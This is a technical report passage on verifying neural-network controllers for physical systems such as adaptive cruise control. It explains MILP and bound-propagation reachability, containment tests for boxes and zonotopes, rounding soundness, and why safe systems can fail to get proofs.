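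$$\sum_i (1 - \zeta_i)\,\underline{\xi}_i \le x_N \le \sum_i (1 - \zeta_i)\,\overline{\xi}_i, \qquad \sum_i (1 - \zeta_i)\,\underline{\pi}_i \le x'_N - c_N \le \sum_i (1 - \zeta_i)\,\overline{\pi}_i, \qquad \sum_i \zeta_i = \kappa - 1.$$

The subscript $N$ marks the non-linear part of the system. The last constraint makes exactly one $\zeta_i$ equal to 0, and the corresponding cell is active. The input must lie in the active cell, and the output can be anything in that cell's range.

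For $x^2$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, splitting the interval into two equal cells gives the output ranges $[0, 0.25]$ and $[0.25, 1]$. An input of 0.9 can then produce any output from 0.25 to 1, although the true value is 0.81. With four cells, the possible outputs narrow to between 0.5625 and 1. Finer precision requires many more cells when there are several variables. Dividing each of two variables into 100 parts already makes 10,000 cells and as many on-off variables. The template also has to bound every variable in the non-linear equations, or the box around them would be infinite.

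### Passing linear bounds through the network

A verifier can avoid the on-off variables by accepting looser bounds. If a neuron's input $u$ lies between a negative number $\ell$ and a positive number $m$, two straight lines enclose its output:

$$\alpha u \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(u) \;\le\; \frac{m}{m - \ell}(u - \ell), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

*Bound propagation* starts from the quantity to be bounded and works backwards layer by layer, replacing each neuron with one of its two bounding lines, until only the network's inputs are left. CROWN is the best-known such method, and the auto_LiRPA software applies it to any calculation built from standard operations, including the physics.

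For $x$ between $-2$ and 2, the function $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is 0 when $x$ is negative, rises to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there, so its true range is $[0, 1]$. Plain interval arithmetic puts the first term in $[0, 2]$ and the second in $[0, 1]$, and subtracting gives $[-1, 2]$. This interval is too wide because the calculation ignores that both terms depend on the same $x$.

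With linear bounds, the first term is at most $0.5x + 1$ and the second is at least $0.5(x - 1)$. When we subtract, $x$ cancels and leaves an upper bound of 1.5. A similar calculation gives a lower bound of $-0.5$. The range $[-0.5, 1.5]$ is tighter than the crude interval but looser than the exact range, which an MILP would find.

We can choose the slope $\alpha$ freely. With $\alpha = 0$ for the second term, the upper bound would have been 2, no better than interval arithmetic. Modern verifiers therefore optimise these slopes. They also split the input range when the bounds are too loose. If we split at $x = 0$, both terms are zero on the left half. On the right half, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is $x$, and suitable lines for the other term give bounds of exactly $[0, 1]$.

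Graphics processors suit this method because every sub-range needs the same short calculation. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the verifier can process tens of thousands of sub-ranges at once. It encloses sines between tangent and secant lines, and products between planes. For example, if $x$ and $y$ have lower limits $\ell_x$ and $\ell_y$, then $(x - \ell_x)(y - \ell_y)$ can't be negative, so $xy \ge \ell_y x + \ell_x y - \ell_x \ell_y$.

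A controller that chooses between separate actions needs an extra step, because the bounds apply to its scores for those actions. In a later chapter of his thesis, Bacci bounds the scores on a box of states to check whether the network always, never or only possibly chooses a given action there. He splits the undecided boxes in half and checks again. A verifier that stops splitting while some boxes are undecided can stay sound by following every action that remains possible.

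*Closing the Loop* combines bound propagation with cutting in a verifier called CLIPPER. On the competition's cruise-control problem, CLIPPER needed 0.5 s, OvertPoly 12 s and OVERTVerify 111 s. On a problem with a steered vehicle, CLIPPER took 79 s and OVERTVerify took more than four and a half hours. Neither CLIPPER nor CORA uses an MILP. CLIPPER produced results for 10 of the 12 problems and CORA for eight.

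### Enclosing continuous motion

For a system that evolves continuously between control instants, the next state comes from solving a differential equation, which usually has no closed-form solution. *Taylor models* enclose the solution with a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error.

Suppose $\dot{x} = -x$, meaning that $x$ shrinks at a rate equal to its own size. Starting from $x_0$ between 1 and 2, a good approximation for times $\tau$ up to 0.1 is

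$$x(\tau) \in x_0\left(1 - \tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2\right) + I.$$

To find a valid $I$, the verifier guesses one and checks it. Every solution satisfies $x(\tau) = x_0 - \int_0^\tau x(r)\,dr$. If we guess $I = [-0.001, 0.001]$ and substitute the polynomial plus this interval for $x$ on the right-hand side, we get the same polynomial back with an error between $-0.00044$ and $0.0001$. This new interval lies inside the guess, which proves that the guess was large enough. If the new interval had not fit inside the guess, the verifier would have had to widen the guess and try again, or take a shorter time step.

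The enclosure covers every moment up to $\tau = 0.1$, so it can serve as the tube for that period. It also keeps $x_0$ as a variable, so if several quantities depend on the same starting value, the verifier can still use that dependence at the next step. Separate intervals would lose it.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) combines CROWN and Taylor models in a tool called DiffReach. At each control instant, CROWN encloses the network's output in a linear function of the state plus an interval. DiffReach then holds the command constant and uses Taylor models to enclose the system's motion until the next instant. Earlier tools also alternated between these two steps, but they converted the sets to boxes before passing them to the network.

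Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on six simulated quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. Over 100 steps of 0.02 s, the computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. In single-quadrotor runs up to five times as long as the main tests, 42% of the continuous-time cases ended with sets of infinite volume. Cutting the sets by roll, pitch and yaw reduced that share to 24%.

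### Why finite-horizon tools can't simply add the containment test

Shen and Chou and *Closing the Loop* both fix the number of steps in advance, and the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial suggests using its reach sets for safety checks over a finite horizon. Bound propagation itself does not require a finite horizon, because a box that contains all successors of the previous box is a valid result for a post operator.

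Some tools gain precision by calculating several steps at once. CLIPPER has a mode that expresses the state at step $t$ in terms of the initial state and all the disturbances since. The resulting set contains every state reachable at step $t$, which is enough for a bounded-time proof. The set need not contain the successors of every state in the previous set, because that previous set may include unreachable states that the longer calculation rules out.

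The containment test can give a wrong answer when a tool bounds each step from the initial state instead of from the previous reach set. Suppose $x' = x + 1$ and the system starts at 0. The tool could return $X_1 = [0, 5]$ and $X_2 = \{2\}$, which are valid bounds because the true states are 1 and 2. $X_2$ lies inside $X_1$, so the test passes, but $x$ grows without bound. A post operator applied to $X_1$ would return at least $[1, 6]$, which does not lie inside $X_1$, so the test would fail.

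CLIPPER's default mode computes each box from the previous box, so its results could be used in a containment test. In discrete time, DiffReach computes each Taylor model from the previous model and outputs a box enclosing it. Each model covers the successors of states in the previous model, but not necessarily those of states in the previous model's larger box, so a containment test would have to compare the models themselves.

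### Where false states come from

Even when the solver finds the exact maximum in every direction, the new piece can contain states that the system can't reach. In the toy example, the rectangle for acceleration includes a gap of 12 m at a speed of 28.6 m/s. A car that ends the step at 28.6 m/s started it at 28.5 m/s and came 5 cm closer to the lead car, so its gap can't exceed 11.95 m. The rectangle includes this corner because the template has no direction that links gap and speed. Adding the limit $h + 0.1v \le 14.81$, which all true successors satisfy, would remove the corner, where $h + 0.1v$ is 14.86.

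Extra directions don't help with gaps inside a set. Suppose a badly trained network brakes at speeds from 28 to 28.2 m/s and from 28.8 to 29, but accelerates in between. After braking, the speed is either between 27.9 and 28.1 or between 28.7 and 28.9. A polyhedron is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a single piece must also include the speeds between those two ranges. The verifier would need to cut the original piece in two and treat the halves separately.

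The MILP encoding of the network adds no false states, since its inequalities describe each ReLU exactly. Bound propagation adds some, as the range $[-0.5, 1.5]$ showed. Non-linear physics adds false states in both approaches, through the table's output ranges or through the lines and intervals that enclose each curve.

At the next step the verifier has to treat all these false states as real, and they produce more. Rotation is particularly bad for boxes. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area. Turning that box by another 45 degrees doubles the area again, and after ten steps it is 1,024 times the original, although the true set has only turned. *Closing the Loop* suggests this is probably why CORA, which uses more flexible shapes than boxes, finished the steered-vehicle problem in 13 s while CLIPPER needed 79 s.

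### Bounds that are too small

Including states that the system never reaches can prevent a proof from succeeding, but it can't make a proof wrong. If a bound is too small, it leaves out states that the system does reach, and the proof may then declare an unsafe system safe. This error also makes a "safe" verdict more likely, since smaller sets more easily avoid the bad set and fit inside earlier ones.

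One possible cause is the constant $M$. If $M = 1$ and a neuron's input is 2, the constraints have no solution. With $s = 0$ the output would have to be 2, which exceeds $M$, and $s = 1$ fails as before. An input of $-2$ has no solution either, because $s = 1$ would require $2 \le 1$. So $M$ has to be at least as large as the absolute value of the neuron's input. If $M$ is too small, the solver ignores the affected states and maximises over the rest without reporting a problem.

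In the toy controller, the braking neuron has input $v - 28$. With $M = 0.6$, the calculation omits every speed above 28.6 m/s. It therefore gives a range of 28.4 to 28.5 m/s for the speeds after braking, when they actually go up to 28.9 m/s.

Bacci and colleagues say only that $M$ must be sufficiently large. The thesis adds that $M$ can come from reachable bounds or be "found empirically". Trying values until the results stop changing may well give a large enough $M$, but it doesn't prove that no neuron input ever exceeds $M$.

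Bacci and colleagues state that the network in their cart-pole study observes the cart's position and velocity as well as the pole's angle and angular velocity, but their template bounds only the angle and angular velocity. After the first step, the abstract reach set therefore allows any cart position and velocity. A neuron with a nonzero weight on either can have an arbitrarily large input, so no finite $M$ is large enough. With a finite $M$, the solver searches only the positions and velocities that keep every neuron within the limit, and the proof doesn't show that the cart stays within that set. Bacci and colleagues write that $M$ doesn't bound the system's states, but here that would be true only if the network ignored the cart's position and velocity. Neither the paper nor the thesis explains how the cart-pole proofs deal with this.

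An enormous $M$ also causes numerical problems. Solvers typically accept an on-off variable $s$ that is only approximately 0 or 1. If 0.00001 counts as 0 and $M$ is a million, then $Ms$ is 10, and a neuron's output can exceed its input by 10 without violating the constraint, which loosens the bounds. Very large numbers also worsen the solver's rounding errors.

Those rounding errors can affect soundness directly. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation, so a solver may discard a branch that contains the true maximum. Even without rounding errors, solvers usually stop once their best solution is close to a proven upper limit. If the permitted difference is one part in 10,000, the solver could underestimate a maximum gap of 12 m by 1.2 mm. The verifier should therefore use the solver's upper limit as the bound,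 not its best solution.

Such errors can cause real verifiers to give wrong results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents efficient techniques for finding cases where two network verifiers are unsound. Zombori and colleagues (2021) exploited numerical weaknesses in a verifier's MILP solver. Both demonstrations concern classifiers, but a post operator that gets its bounds from the same solvers has the same weaknesses.

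### The network that actually runs

Even if the verifier used exact arithmetic, its reach sets could miss some of the deployed controller's behavior, because the controller also rounds. In standard double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ is 0 if the computer works from left to right, since it can't store $2^{53} + 1$. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same network may give slightly different outputs for the same input.

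Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that a verifier can correctly bound the exact mathematical network and still fail to bound the deployed one. They also built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the operations, and all the verifiers they tested missed the change. Someone has to design such a network deliberately. In an ordinary trained network the differences are likely to be tiny, but when two actions are nearly tied, a tiny difference can make the controller accelerate instead of brake.

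In a closed loop, the verifier can allow for rounding errors if it has a proven limit $\varepsilon$ on how much they can change the difference between two scores. It then treats an action as possible whenever its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the highest. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the toy controller could take either action between 28.49 and 28.51 m/s, so the post operator would follow both there. Proving the limit is hard, since Szász and colleagues show that rounding can change the difference by an arbitrarily large amount in a network designed to mislead the verifier. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known bound, as one way to make deployed networks verifiable.

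Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for general-purpose program verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and raised 121 false alarms. PeSCo wrongly confirmed the property being checked in at least 10 tasks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses floating-point execution in certificates that small changes to an input won't change a network's answer.

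### Making the bounds trustworthy

A verifier can prove that a value of $M$ is valid before it builds the MILP. Interval arithmetic or bound propagation over the current piece gives a range for each neuron's input, and the largest absolute value in that range is a valid $M$ for that neuron. For the toy controller's braking neuron, the input $v - 28$ lies between 0 and 1, so $M = 1$ is enough. A neuron whose input can't change sign doesn't need an on-off variable. The verifier has to repeat the calculation for every new piece. If a piece is unbounded in a variable the network depends on, the calculation visibly fails rather than giving an $M$ that wrongly excludes states.

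These preliminary bounds need *outward rounding*, which means rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The interval then contains the exact result despite the computer's limited precision, but it may not contain the deployed network's result. Szász and colleagues' guarantee covers that result only if we also know an order of operations that produces the most extreme value.

The solver's answers can come with certificates that a separate program checks. In the toy example, the largest gap after braking is 11.95 m. To prove this, take the constraint $h \le 12$ once and the constraint $v \ge 28.5$ with weight 0.1, and combine them:

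$$h' = h + 0.1(28 - v) \le 12 + 0.1(28 - 28.5) = 11.95.$$

The weights 1 and 0.1 are the certificate. A small program can check the sum with exact fractions, so the result doesn't depend on the solver that found the weights being correct. If the weights are slightly off, the checker can use the known ranges of the variables to bound the terms that don't cancel, which gives a slightly larger but still valid limit. An MILP needs a certificate for every branch the solver closed, plus a check that those branches cover all the on-off combinations.

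## How is containment checked, and what does it cost?

How much computation the containment test takes depends mostly on how the verifier stores its sets. If two pieces share a template, checking whether one contains the other takes a handful of comparisons, but for some other shapes no known method is fast in every case.

### Two pieces with the same template

Suppose a new piece $P$ and an earlier piece $Q$ use the same directions $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$, with one limit per direction:

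$$P = \{x : \langle \delta_i, x \rangle \le p_i \text{ for all } i\}, \qquad Q = \{x : \langle \delta_i, x \rangle \le q_i \text{ for all } i\}.$$

If $p_i \le q_i$ in every direction, $P$ lies inside $Q$. The converse holds if the limits of $P$ are *tight*, meaning that states in $P$ come right up to each limit. In that case, if $p_i > q_i$ in some direction, $P$ contains a state beyond $Q$'s limit in that direction.

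In the toy example of the last section, the car started with a gap of 10 to 12 m and a speed of 28 to 29 m/s, and acceleration led to a new box:

| Limit | New box | Earlier box | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 12 m | 12 m | yes |
| Smallest gap | 9.95 m | 10 m | no |
| Largest speed | 28.6 m/s | 29 m/s | yes |
| Smallest speed | 28.1 m/s | 28 m/s | yes |

The new box sticks out by 5 cm, so the test fails.

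Loose limits on $P$ can make the test miss a true containment but never report a false one. If the verifier also stored $h + v \le 100$ for the new box and $h + v \le 41$ for the earlier one, the comparison would fail in that direction, although no state in the new box has $h + v$ above 40.6. An exact MILP solution gives tight limits, but bound propagation may not. The verifier can tighten them by solving one linear program per direction, which maximises that direction over $P$.

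The same approach works when the two templates differ. The verifier maximises each of $Q$'s directions over $P$ and compares each maximum with $Q$'s limit in that direction. Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* that checking containment in a polytope described by inequalities takes only polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size).

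Comparing pieces in pairs takes little computation. For 10,000 pieces with eight directions each, there are about 50 million pairs and at most 400 million comparisons, which a modern processor can do in roughly a second. Computing the successors of those pieces in the cruise-control study would require solving 160,000 MILPs.

### A piece covered by several others

The interval $[0, 2]$ lies inside $[0, 1.2] \cup [0.8, 2]$ but inside neither piece alone. A verifier that compares each new piece with the earlier pieces one at a time misses this containment. Its "safe" verdicts are still sound, because a piece that lies inside one earlier piece also lies inside the union.

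The verifier misses a chance to stop, and instead keeps $[0, 2]$ as a new piece and computes its successors. If the post operator gives a looser result for the whole interval than for the two parts, some of the extra states may be in the bad set, and the procedure ends inconclusively when it could have ended with a proof. Cutting the new piece at 1 would help here, since $[0, 1]$ and $[1, 2]$ each fit inside one earlier piece, but in general the verifier has to find where to cut.

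The exact check looks for a counterexample, a state in $P$ that lies outside every earlier piece. A state is outside a piece if it breaks at least one of that piece's limits. If $q_{j,i}$ is the limit of piece $Q_j$ in direction $\delta_i$, the containment fails exactly when

$$\text{some } x \in P \text{ satisfies: for every } j \text{ there is an } i \text{ with } \langle \delta_i, x \rangle > q_{j,i}.$$

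In the interval example, a counterexample would have to be below 0 or above 1.2, and also below 0.8 or above 2. Of the four combinations, three require a number outside $[0, 2]$, and the fourth requires a number both above 1.2 and below 0.8. There is no counterexample, so the containment holds. If the second piece started at 1.3 instead of 0.8, 1.25 would be a counterexample.

With $n$ earlier pieces and $m$ limits each, there are $m^n$ combinations, and each is a linear program. For 100 boxes in the plane, that is $4^{100}$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. If the pieces share a template, only the strictest broken limit in each direction matters, so at most $(n+1)^m$ combinations are distinct. That is about $10^8$ for the 100 boxes, but about $10^{16}$ with eight directions. A solver can avoid checking most combinations by treating the search as an MILP with an on-off variable for each limit.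 It can also ignore every earlier piece that doesn't overlap $P$.

Even for boxes, the exact check is hard if the number of dimensions can grow. Suppose a logical formula requires several clauses to hold at once, one of them being "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$". Each variable has an axis from 0 to 1, where values below ½ mean false and values above ½ mean true. The example clause fails when $a$ is false, $b$ is true and $c$ is false, and these points form a box. A point outside every clause's box satisfies the whole formula, so the boxes cover the cube exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is a standard hard problem.

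Deciding whether a set of boxes covers a given box is thus *coNP-complete*. One uncovered point is enough to refute a covering, but a method that always gives the right answer in polynomial time exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For a fixed dimension $d$, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Known algorithms compute the volume of a union of $n$ boxes in time of order $n^{d/2}$ for $d \ge 3$, and the verifier can compare the volume covered inside $P$ with the volume of $P$. The full cruise-control model has six state variables, so the time is of order $n^3$, which is a billion for 1,000 pieces.

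### Why zonotopes are hard to compare

A *zonotope* is a set of the form

$$Z = \{c + G\beta : \beta \in [-1, 1]^m\}.$$

A zonotope has a centre $c$ and $m$ *generators*, the columns of the matrix $G$, and each generator can be added to the centre with any weight from $-1$ to 1. Zonotopes suit the post operator well because a linear step multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix, so a rotated zonotope is still a zonotope and avoids the growth that occurs with rotated boxes. If the disturbance set is also a zonotope, adding it simply appends its generators to the list.

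The list of generators is short, but it doesn't show where the set's boundary is. A zonotope with $m$ generators in $n$ dimensions can have up to $2\binom{m}{n-1}$ faces. With 30 generators in six dimensions, 186 numbers describe a set with up to 285,012 faces.

Checking whether a point lies in a zonotope is easy, because a linear program can search for suitable weights. To check whether a zonotope $Z_1$ lies inside another, $Z_2$, it is enough to test the corners of $Z_1$, but $m_1$ generators can produce up to $2^{m_1}$ candidate corners. Kulmburg and Althoff prove in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem* that no polynomial-time method can decide containment unless P = NP, even when the inner set is a cube. They show that finding the largest cube inside a zonotope is as hard as computing a certain radius of a slanted box, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

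Checking the reverse, whether a zonotope lies inside a cube, only requires adding up the absolute values in each row of $G$. The problem is hard when the outer set is given without a list of its faces. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, cite an older result of the same kind by Freund and Orlin: it is coNP-complete to decide whether a polytope described by inequalities lies inside one described by its corners.

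Kulmburg and Althoff also tried exact methods on random zonotopes with twice as many generators as dimensions. Checking every corner took up to 120 s in six dimensions. Computing every face of the outer zonotope was impossible above ten dimensions because it would have needed about 800 GB of memory.

In practice, verifiers can use a linear program from Sadraddini and Tedrake. It looks for a matrix $\Gamma$ and a vector $\gamma$ with

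$$G_1 = G_2\Gamma, \qquad c_1 - c_2 = G_2\gamma, \qquad |\gamma_i| + \sum_j |\Gamma_{ij}| \le 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $\Gamma$ and $\gamma$ express the inner generators and the shift between the centres in terms of the outer generators. Any point of the inner zonotope is $c_1 + G_1\beta = c_2 + G_2(\gamma + \Gamma\beta)$, and the last condition keeps every weight in $\gamma + \Gamma\beta$ between $-1$ and $1$, so a solution proves containment. There may be no solution even when containment holds, because a single matrix $\Gamma$ has to work for every point.

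This condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024) correctly state in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*. Kulmburg and Althoff call it "necessary but not sufficient", which appears to be a slip, since that would make it useless for a proof. The 2024 paper also proves a bound on the condition's error factor, which, as Eisenbrand and colleagues summarise it, grows at most with the square root of the number of generators. If the inner zonotope would still fit after being enlarged by that factor, the linear program is certain to confirm the containment. Kulmburg and colleagues describe the condition as surprisingly accurate in practice.

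Randomised methods are less useful for confirming containment. The algorithm of Eisenbrand and colleagues has an error factor of order $\sqrt{d/\log d}$, which depends only on the dimension $d$. It either finds a point of the inner set outside the outer one or reports that the inner set fits once the outer one is enlarged by that factor. The user can make the probability of a wrong report as small as they like. In *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff also propose two methods that confirm or disprove containment with a certain probability. Probable containment does not prove safety, but finding a point outside disproves containment, so the verifier can move on to the next step without waiting for a slower check. Kulmburg and Althoff recommend running the linear program alongside a search for such a point,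 because in high dimensions the linear program was faster when containment held and the search was faster when it didn't.

### Zonotopes with an invertible matrix

Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, designed a shape that is easier to check for containment. They built it for networks that contain an iterative solver, which applies the same layer repeatedly until the values settle. Their verifier, Craft, bounds the final values for a whole set of inputs, such as all images close to a given one. Craft also has to detect when a new set lies inside an earlier one, although it involves no controller or physical system.

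Their *CH-Zonotope* adds a box to a zonotope:

$$\{a + A\nu + \mathrm{diag}(b)\,\eta : \nu, \eta \in [-1, 1]^p\}.$$

Here $a$ is the centre, $b$ lists the half-widths of the box, and the outer set's matrix $A$ must be square and invertible. The zonotope part therefore has as many generators as dimensions, and each of its points has only one set of weights. Multiplying by $A^{-1}$ gives these weights directly, without solving a linear program.

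A second CH-Zonotope with centre $a'$, matrix $A'$ and half-widths $b'$ lies inside the first if

$$|A^{-1}A'|\,\mathbf{1} + |A^{-1}\mathrm{diag}(\max(0, |a' - a| + b' - b))|\,\mathbf{1} \le \mathbf{1}$$

holds in every row, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The first term adds up how much of each outer generator the inner generators need. The second term does the same for any shift of the centre and any box width that the outer box can't cover.

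Take an outer set with no box, centred at the origin, and a square with sides from $-r$ to $r$:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A' = \begin{pmatrix} r & 0 \\ 0 & r \end{pmatrix}.$$

The outer set is a diamond with corners at distance 2 from the centre. Each generator of the square is a combination of the diamond's generators with coefficients $\pm r/2$. The absolute values in each row of the coefficient matrix sum to $r$, so the test passes when $r \le 1$. This bound is exact, because the corner $(r, r)$ leaves the diamond when $r$ exceeds 1.

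When the sets include a box, the test can fail even though one set contains the other. For example, the interval $[-2, 2]$ can be stored with $A = 1$ and $b = 1$, or with $A' = 2$ and $b' = 0$. If the first is the outer set and the second the inner one, the left side of the condition is 2 and the test fails, although the two sets are identical. This happens because the test doesn't use the outer box to cover any of the inner set's generator.

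Each step through the network can add generators, so Craft regularly replaces them with $p$ new ones, long enough to cover everything the old ones covered. This enlarges the set slightly but keeps its description from growing. The containment check then takes time of order $p^3$, compared with an estimated $p^6$ for the linear program. In a test with 40 dimensions, Müller and colleagues found that their check was only 1.8% less precise on average than the linear program and more than 10,000 times faster. The linear program took over 500 s per check on average, and verifying one property can require hundreds of checks.

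The difference may matter less for the controllers in this report. If computation time grows with the sixth power of the dimension, 500 s in 40 dimensions corresponds to about 6 ms in six, the size of the cruise-control model. But for the 72 state variables of Shen and Chou's six quadrotors, the time would be almost five hours.

Craft keeps the ten most recent sets that it has simplified in this way and compares the newest set with each of them separately, not with their union. Once the test passes, it continues iterating to shrink the result and uses only the final set, which is enough to bound a solver's final values. To prove a controller safe, a verifier would also have to check that every intermediate set avoids $B$.

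### What merging contained pieces saves

With many pieces, the containment check needs an efficient way to find which ones to compare. One of Bacci's pendulum experiments produced about 160,000 abstract states after only seven steps, which makes nearly 13 billion pairs. He stores the boxes in an *R-tree*, a structure from map software that groups nearby boxes inside larger ones. If a new box doesn't overlap a larger box, the search can skip everything inside the larger one.

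Chapter 6 of Bacci's thesis measures the effect of merging pieces that lie inside earlier ones. Its controllers choose actions at random, so the results are upper bounds on the probability of failure. The verifier computes a range for the probability of each action in a piece and splits the piece if a range is too wide. The maximum width was 0.1 for a bouncing ball, 0.33 for the cruise-control runs below and 0.5 for the pendulum. The arrows show the change when he switched merging on.

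| System and shape | Steps | Pieces without merging | Pieces kept, plus merged | Minutes | Failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, rectangles | 20 | 18,890 | 1,727 + 5,534 | 91 → 30 | 0.006 → 0.63 |
| Ball, octagons | 20 | 13,437 | 2,489 + 3,045 | 111 → 33 | 0 → 0 |
| Cruise control, rectangles | 7 | 11,334 | 1,522 + 4,770 | 176 → 85 | 0.040 → 0.084 |
| Cruise control, octagons | 7 | 7,609 | 1,415 + 2,299 | 152 → 60 | 0.031 → 0.078 |
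| Cruise control, custom template | 7 | 6,710 | 2,440 + 2,475 | 113 → 70 | 0.038 → 0.47 |
| Pendulum, rectangles | 6 | 5,436 | 1,494 + 3,788 | 69 → 71 | 0.057 → 0.057 |

For the ball with rectangles, merging cut the number of pieces kept by a factor of 11 but made the run only three times faster. A likely reason is that the verifier must compute a piece before it can check whether an earlier one contains it. The kept and merged pieces total 7,261, which is fewer than without merging by a factor of about 2.6, close to the speed-up. For the pendulum, the same total is 5,282, barely less than the 5,436 without merging, and the running time hardly changed.

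Merging also made some of the bounds much worse. A merged piece gets the failure probability of the larger piece, which may include states far closer to failure. Bacci reports that with rectangles, a few very large pieces for the ball ended up containing most of the others, and the bound rose sharply when one of them reached a failure state. But in cruise control with octagons and a permitted width of 0.5, merging cut the time from 52 to 30 minutes without changing the bound of 0.12.

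A yes-or-no safety proof doesn't pay this price, because the larger piece's successors have to avoid the bad set anyway.

### Rounding and tolerance

Comparing two stored numbers is exact, but the numbers may contain rounding errors. For example, suppose the scalar system $x' = 0.5x + c$, with disturbances of up to 0.1, starts from $[1, 2]$. The lower ends of its reach sets are 1, 0.4, 0.1, −0.05 and so on, approaching −0.2 without reaching it. In exact arithmetic, each new set therefore extends below all the earlier ones, and the containment test never passes.

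Near −0.2, double-precision numbers are about $2.8 \times 10^{-17}$ apart. After roughly 55 steps, the remaining distance is smaller than that and the computed lower end stops moving. A verifier that rounds to the nearest number and then compares the sets will report a containment. The verdict "safe" happens to be right, because $[-0.2, 2]$ is an invariant. But the verifier hasn't proved it, because rounding to the nearest number can cut off true successors, which the post operator must never do.

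The same mistake can also certify an unsafe system. Graphics processors often use single precision, in which numbers near 10 are about one millionth apart. Suppose two cars are 10 m apart and the gap shrinks by 0.4 micrometres in each 0.1 s step, so they collide after about a month. In single precision, the computed gap rounds back to 10 m after every step, so the computed set never changes and the test passes at the first step.

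Outward rounding prevents this. The verifier rounds the smallest gap down, so the computed gap shrinks by about a micrometre at every step and the test correctly fails. In the scalar example, the lower end still settles under outward rounding, at a number just below −0.2, but the containment is now genuine because the stored interval contains all its successors. Rounding enlarges the sets just enough to give a valid proof that exact arithmetic would never reach.

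Many programs also use a *tolerance*, treating a limit as satisfied if a number exceeds it by only a small amount. This can make an unsafe rule pass the test. Under the crude cruise-control rule from the first section, a car that starts at 27.98 m/s, 10 m behind the lead car, has the same speed two steps later but a gap of 9.994 m. With a tolerance of 1 cm, the new state counts as contained in the first one and the verifier reports that the rule is safe, although the cars touch at step 3,334.

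A verifier can safely allow a tolerance if it enlarges each piece by that amount before computing the piece's successors. In this example, the first piece would then cover gaps from 9.99 to 10.01 m. Two steps later, the smallest gap would be at most 9.984 m, which is outside that range, so the test would fail.

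## Why can a safe system fail to get a proof?

The procedure can fail on a safe system in two ways. It can stop at a false alarm, or it can run forever because every new set contains states that the earlier sets lack. Computing the sets more precisely makes them smaller, which makes false alarms less likely but can cause the procedure to run forever.

### How rotation causes a spurious alarm

Consider a closed loop that turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step:

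$$x_1' = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad x_2' = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad X_0 = [-1, 1]^2, \qquad B = \{|x_1| \ge 2.5\}.$$

Rotating a state doesn't change its distance from the origin. The corners of $X_0$ are its farthest points, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, so every true state stays within 1.42 of the origin and the system is safe.

Suppose the verifier encloses each new set in an upright box. If both variables lie between $-r$ and $r$, then $x_1'$ can be as large as $2r/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}\,r$, so every step makes the box 41% wider.

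| Step | Largest true value of $x_1$ | Half-width of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 |

At step 3 the box overlaps $B$, and the procedure stops with an inconclusive result. The error begins at step 1, where the true set is a diamond with its corners on the axes. The box around it has a corner at $(1.41, 1.41)$, which is outside the true set and 2 from the origin. The next step rotates this corner onto an axis, and the new box must extend far enough to contain it.

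Cutting the boxes into smaller ones can delay the alarm but can't lead to a proof, because no finite union of boxes is a safe invariant for this system. Eight turns bring every state back to where it started, so if a union of boxes contained all its successors, turning it by 45 degrees would have to give the same set. But the union's edges are parallel to the axes, and the turn would make them diagonal, so the set could stay the same only if it had no edges. Only the whole plane has no edges, and it is unsafe because it includes $B$. An octagonal template also allows diagonal edges, so the verifier can describe both the square and the diamond exactly. $X_2$ then equals $X_0$, and the containment test passes at $k = 2$.

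Numerical analysts call this growth the *wrapping effect*. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives a factor of $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$ for the increase in width when a square is turned by an angle $\theta$ and then boxed. One full turn in eight steps of 45 degrees makes the box 16 times as wide. Shorter steps widen the box more, and 360 steps of one degree make it about 480 times as wide.

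The same thing happens inside a neural network if the verifier puts a box around the values after every layer. According to *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024), the bounds then grow exponentially with the number of layers, even if the layers only rotate their inputs. In a closed loop, each step starts from the enlarged set from the step before, and *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) notes that these errors can compound significantly.

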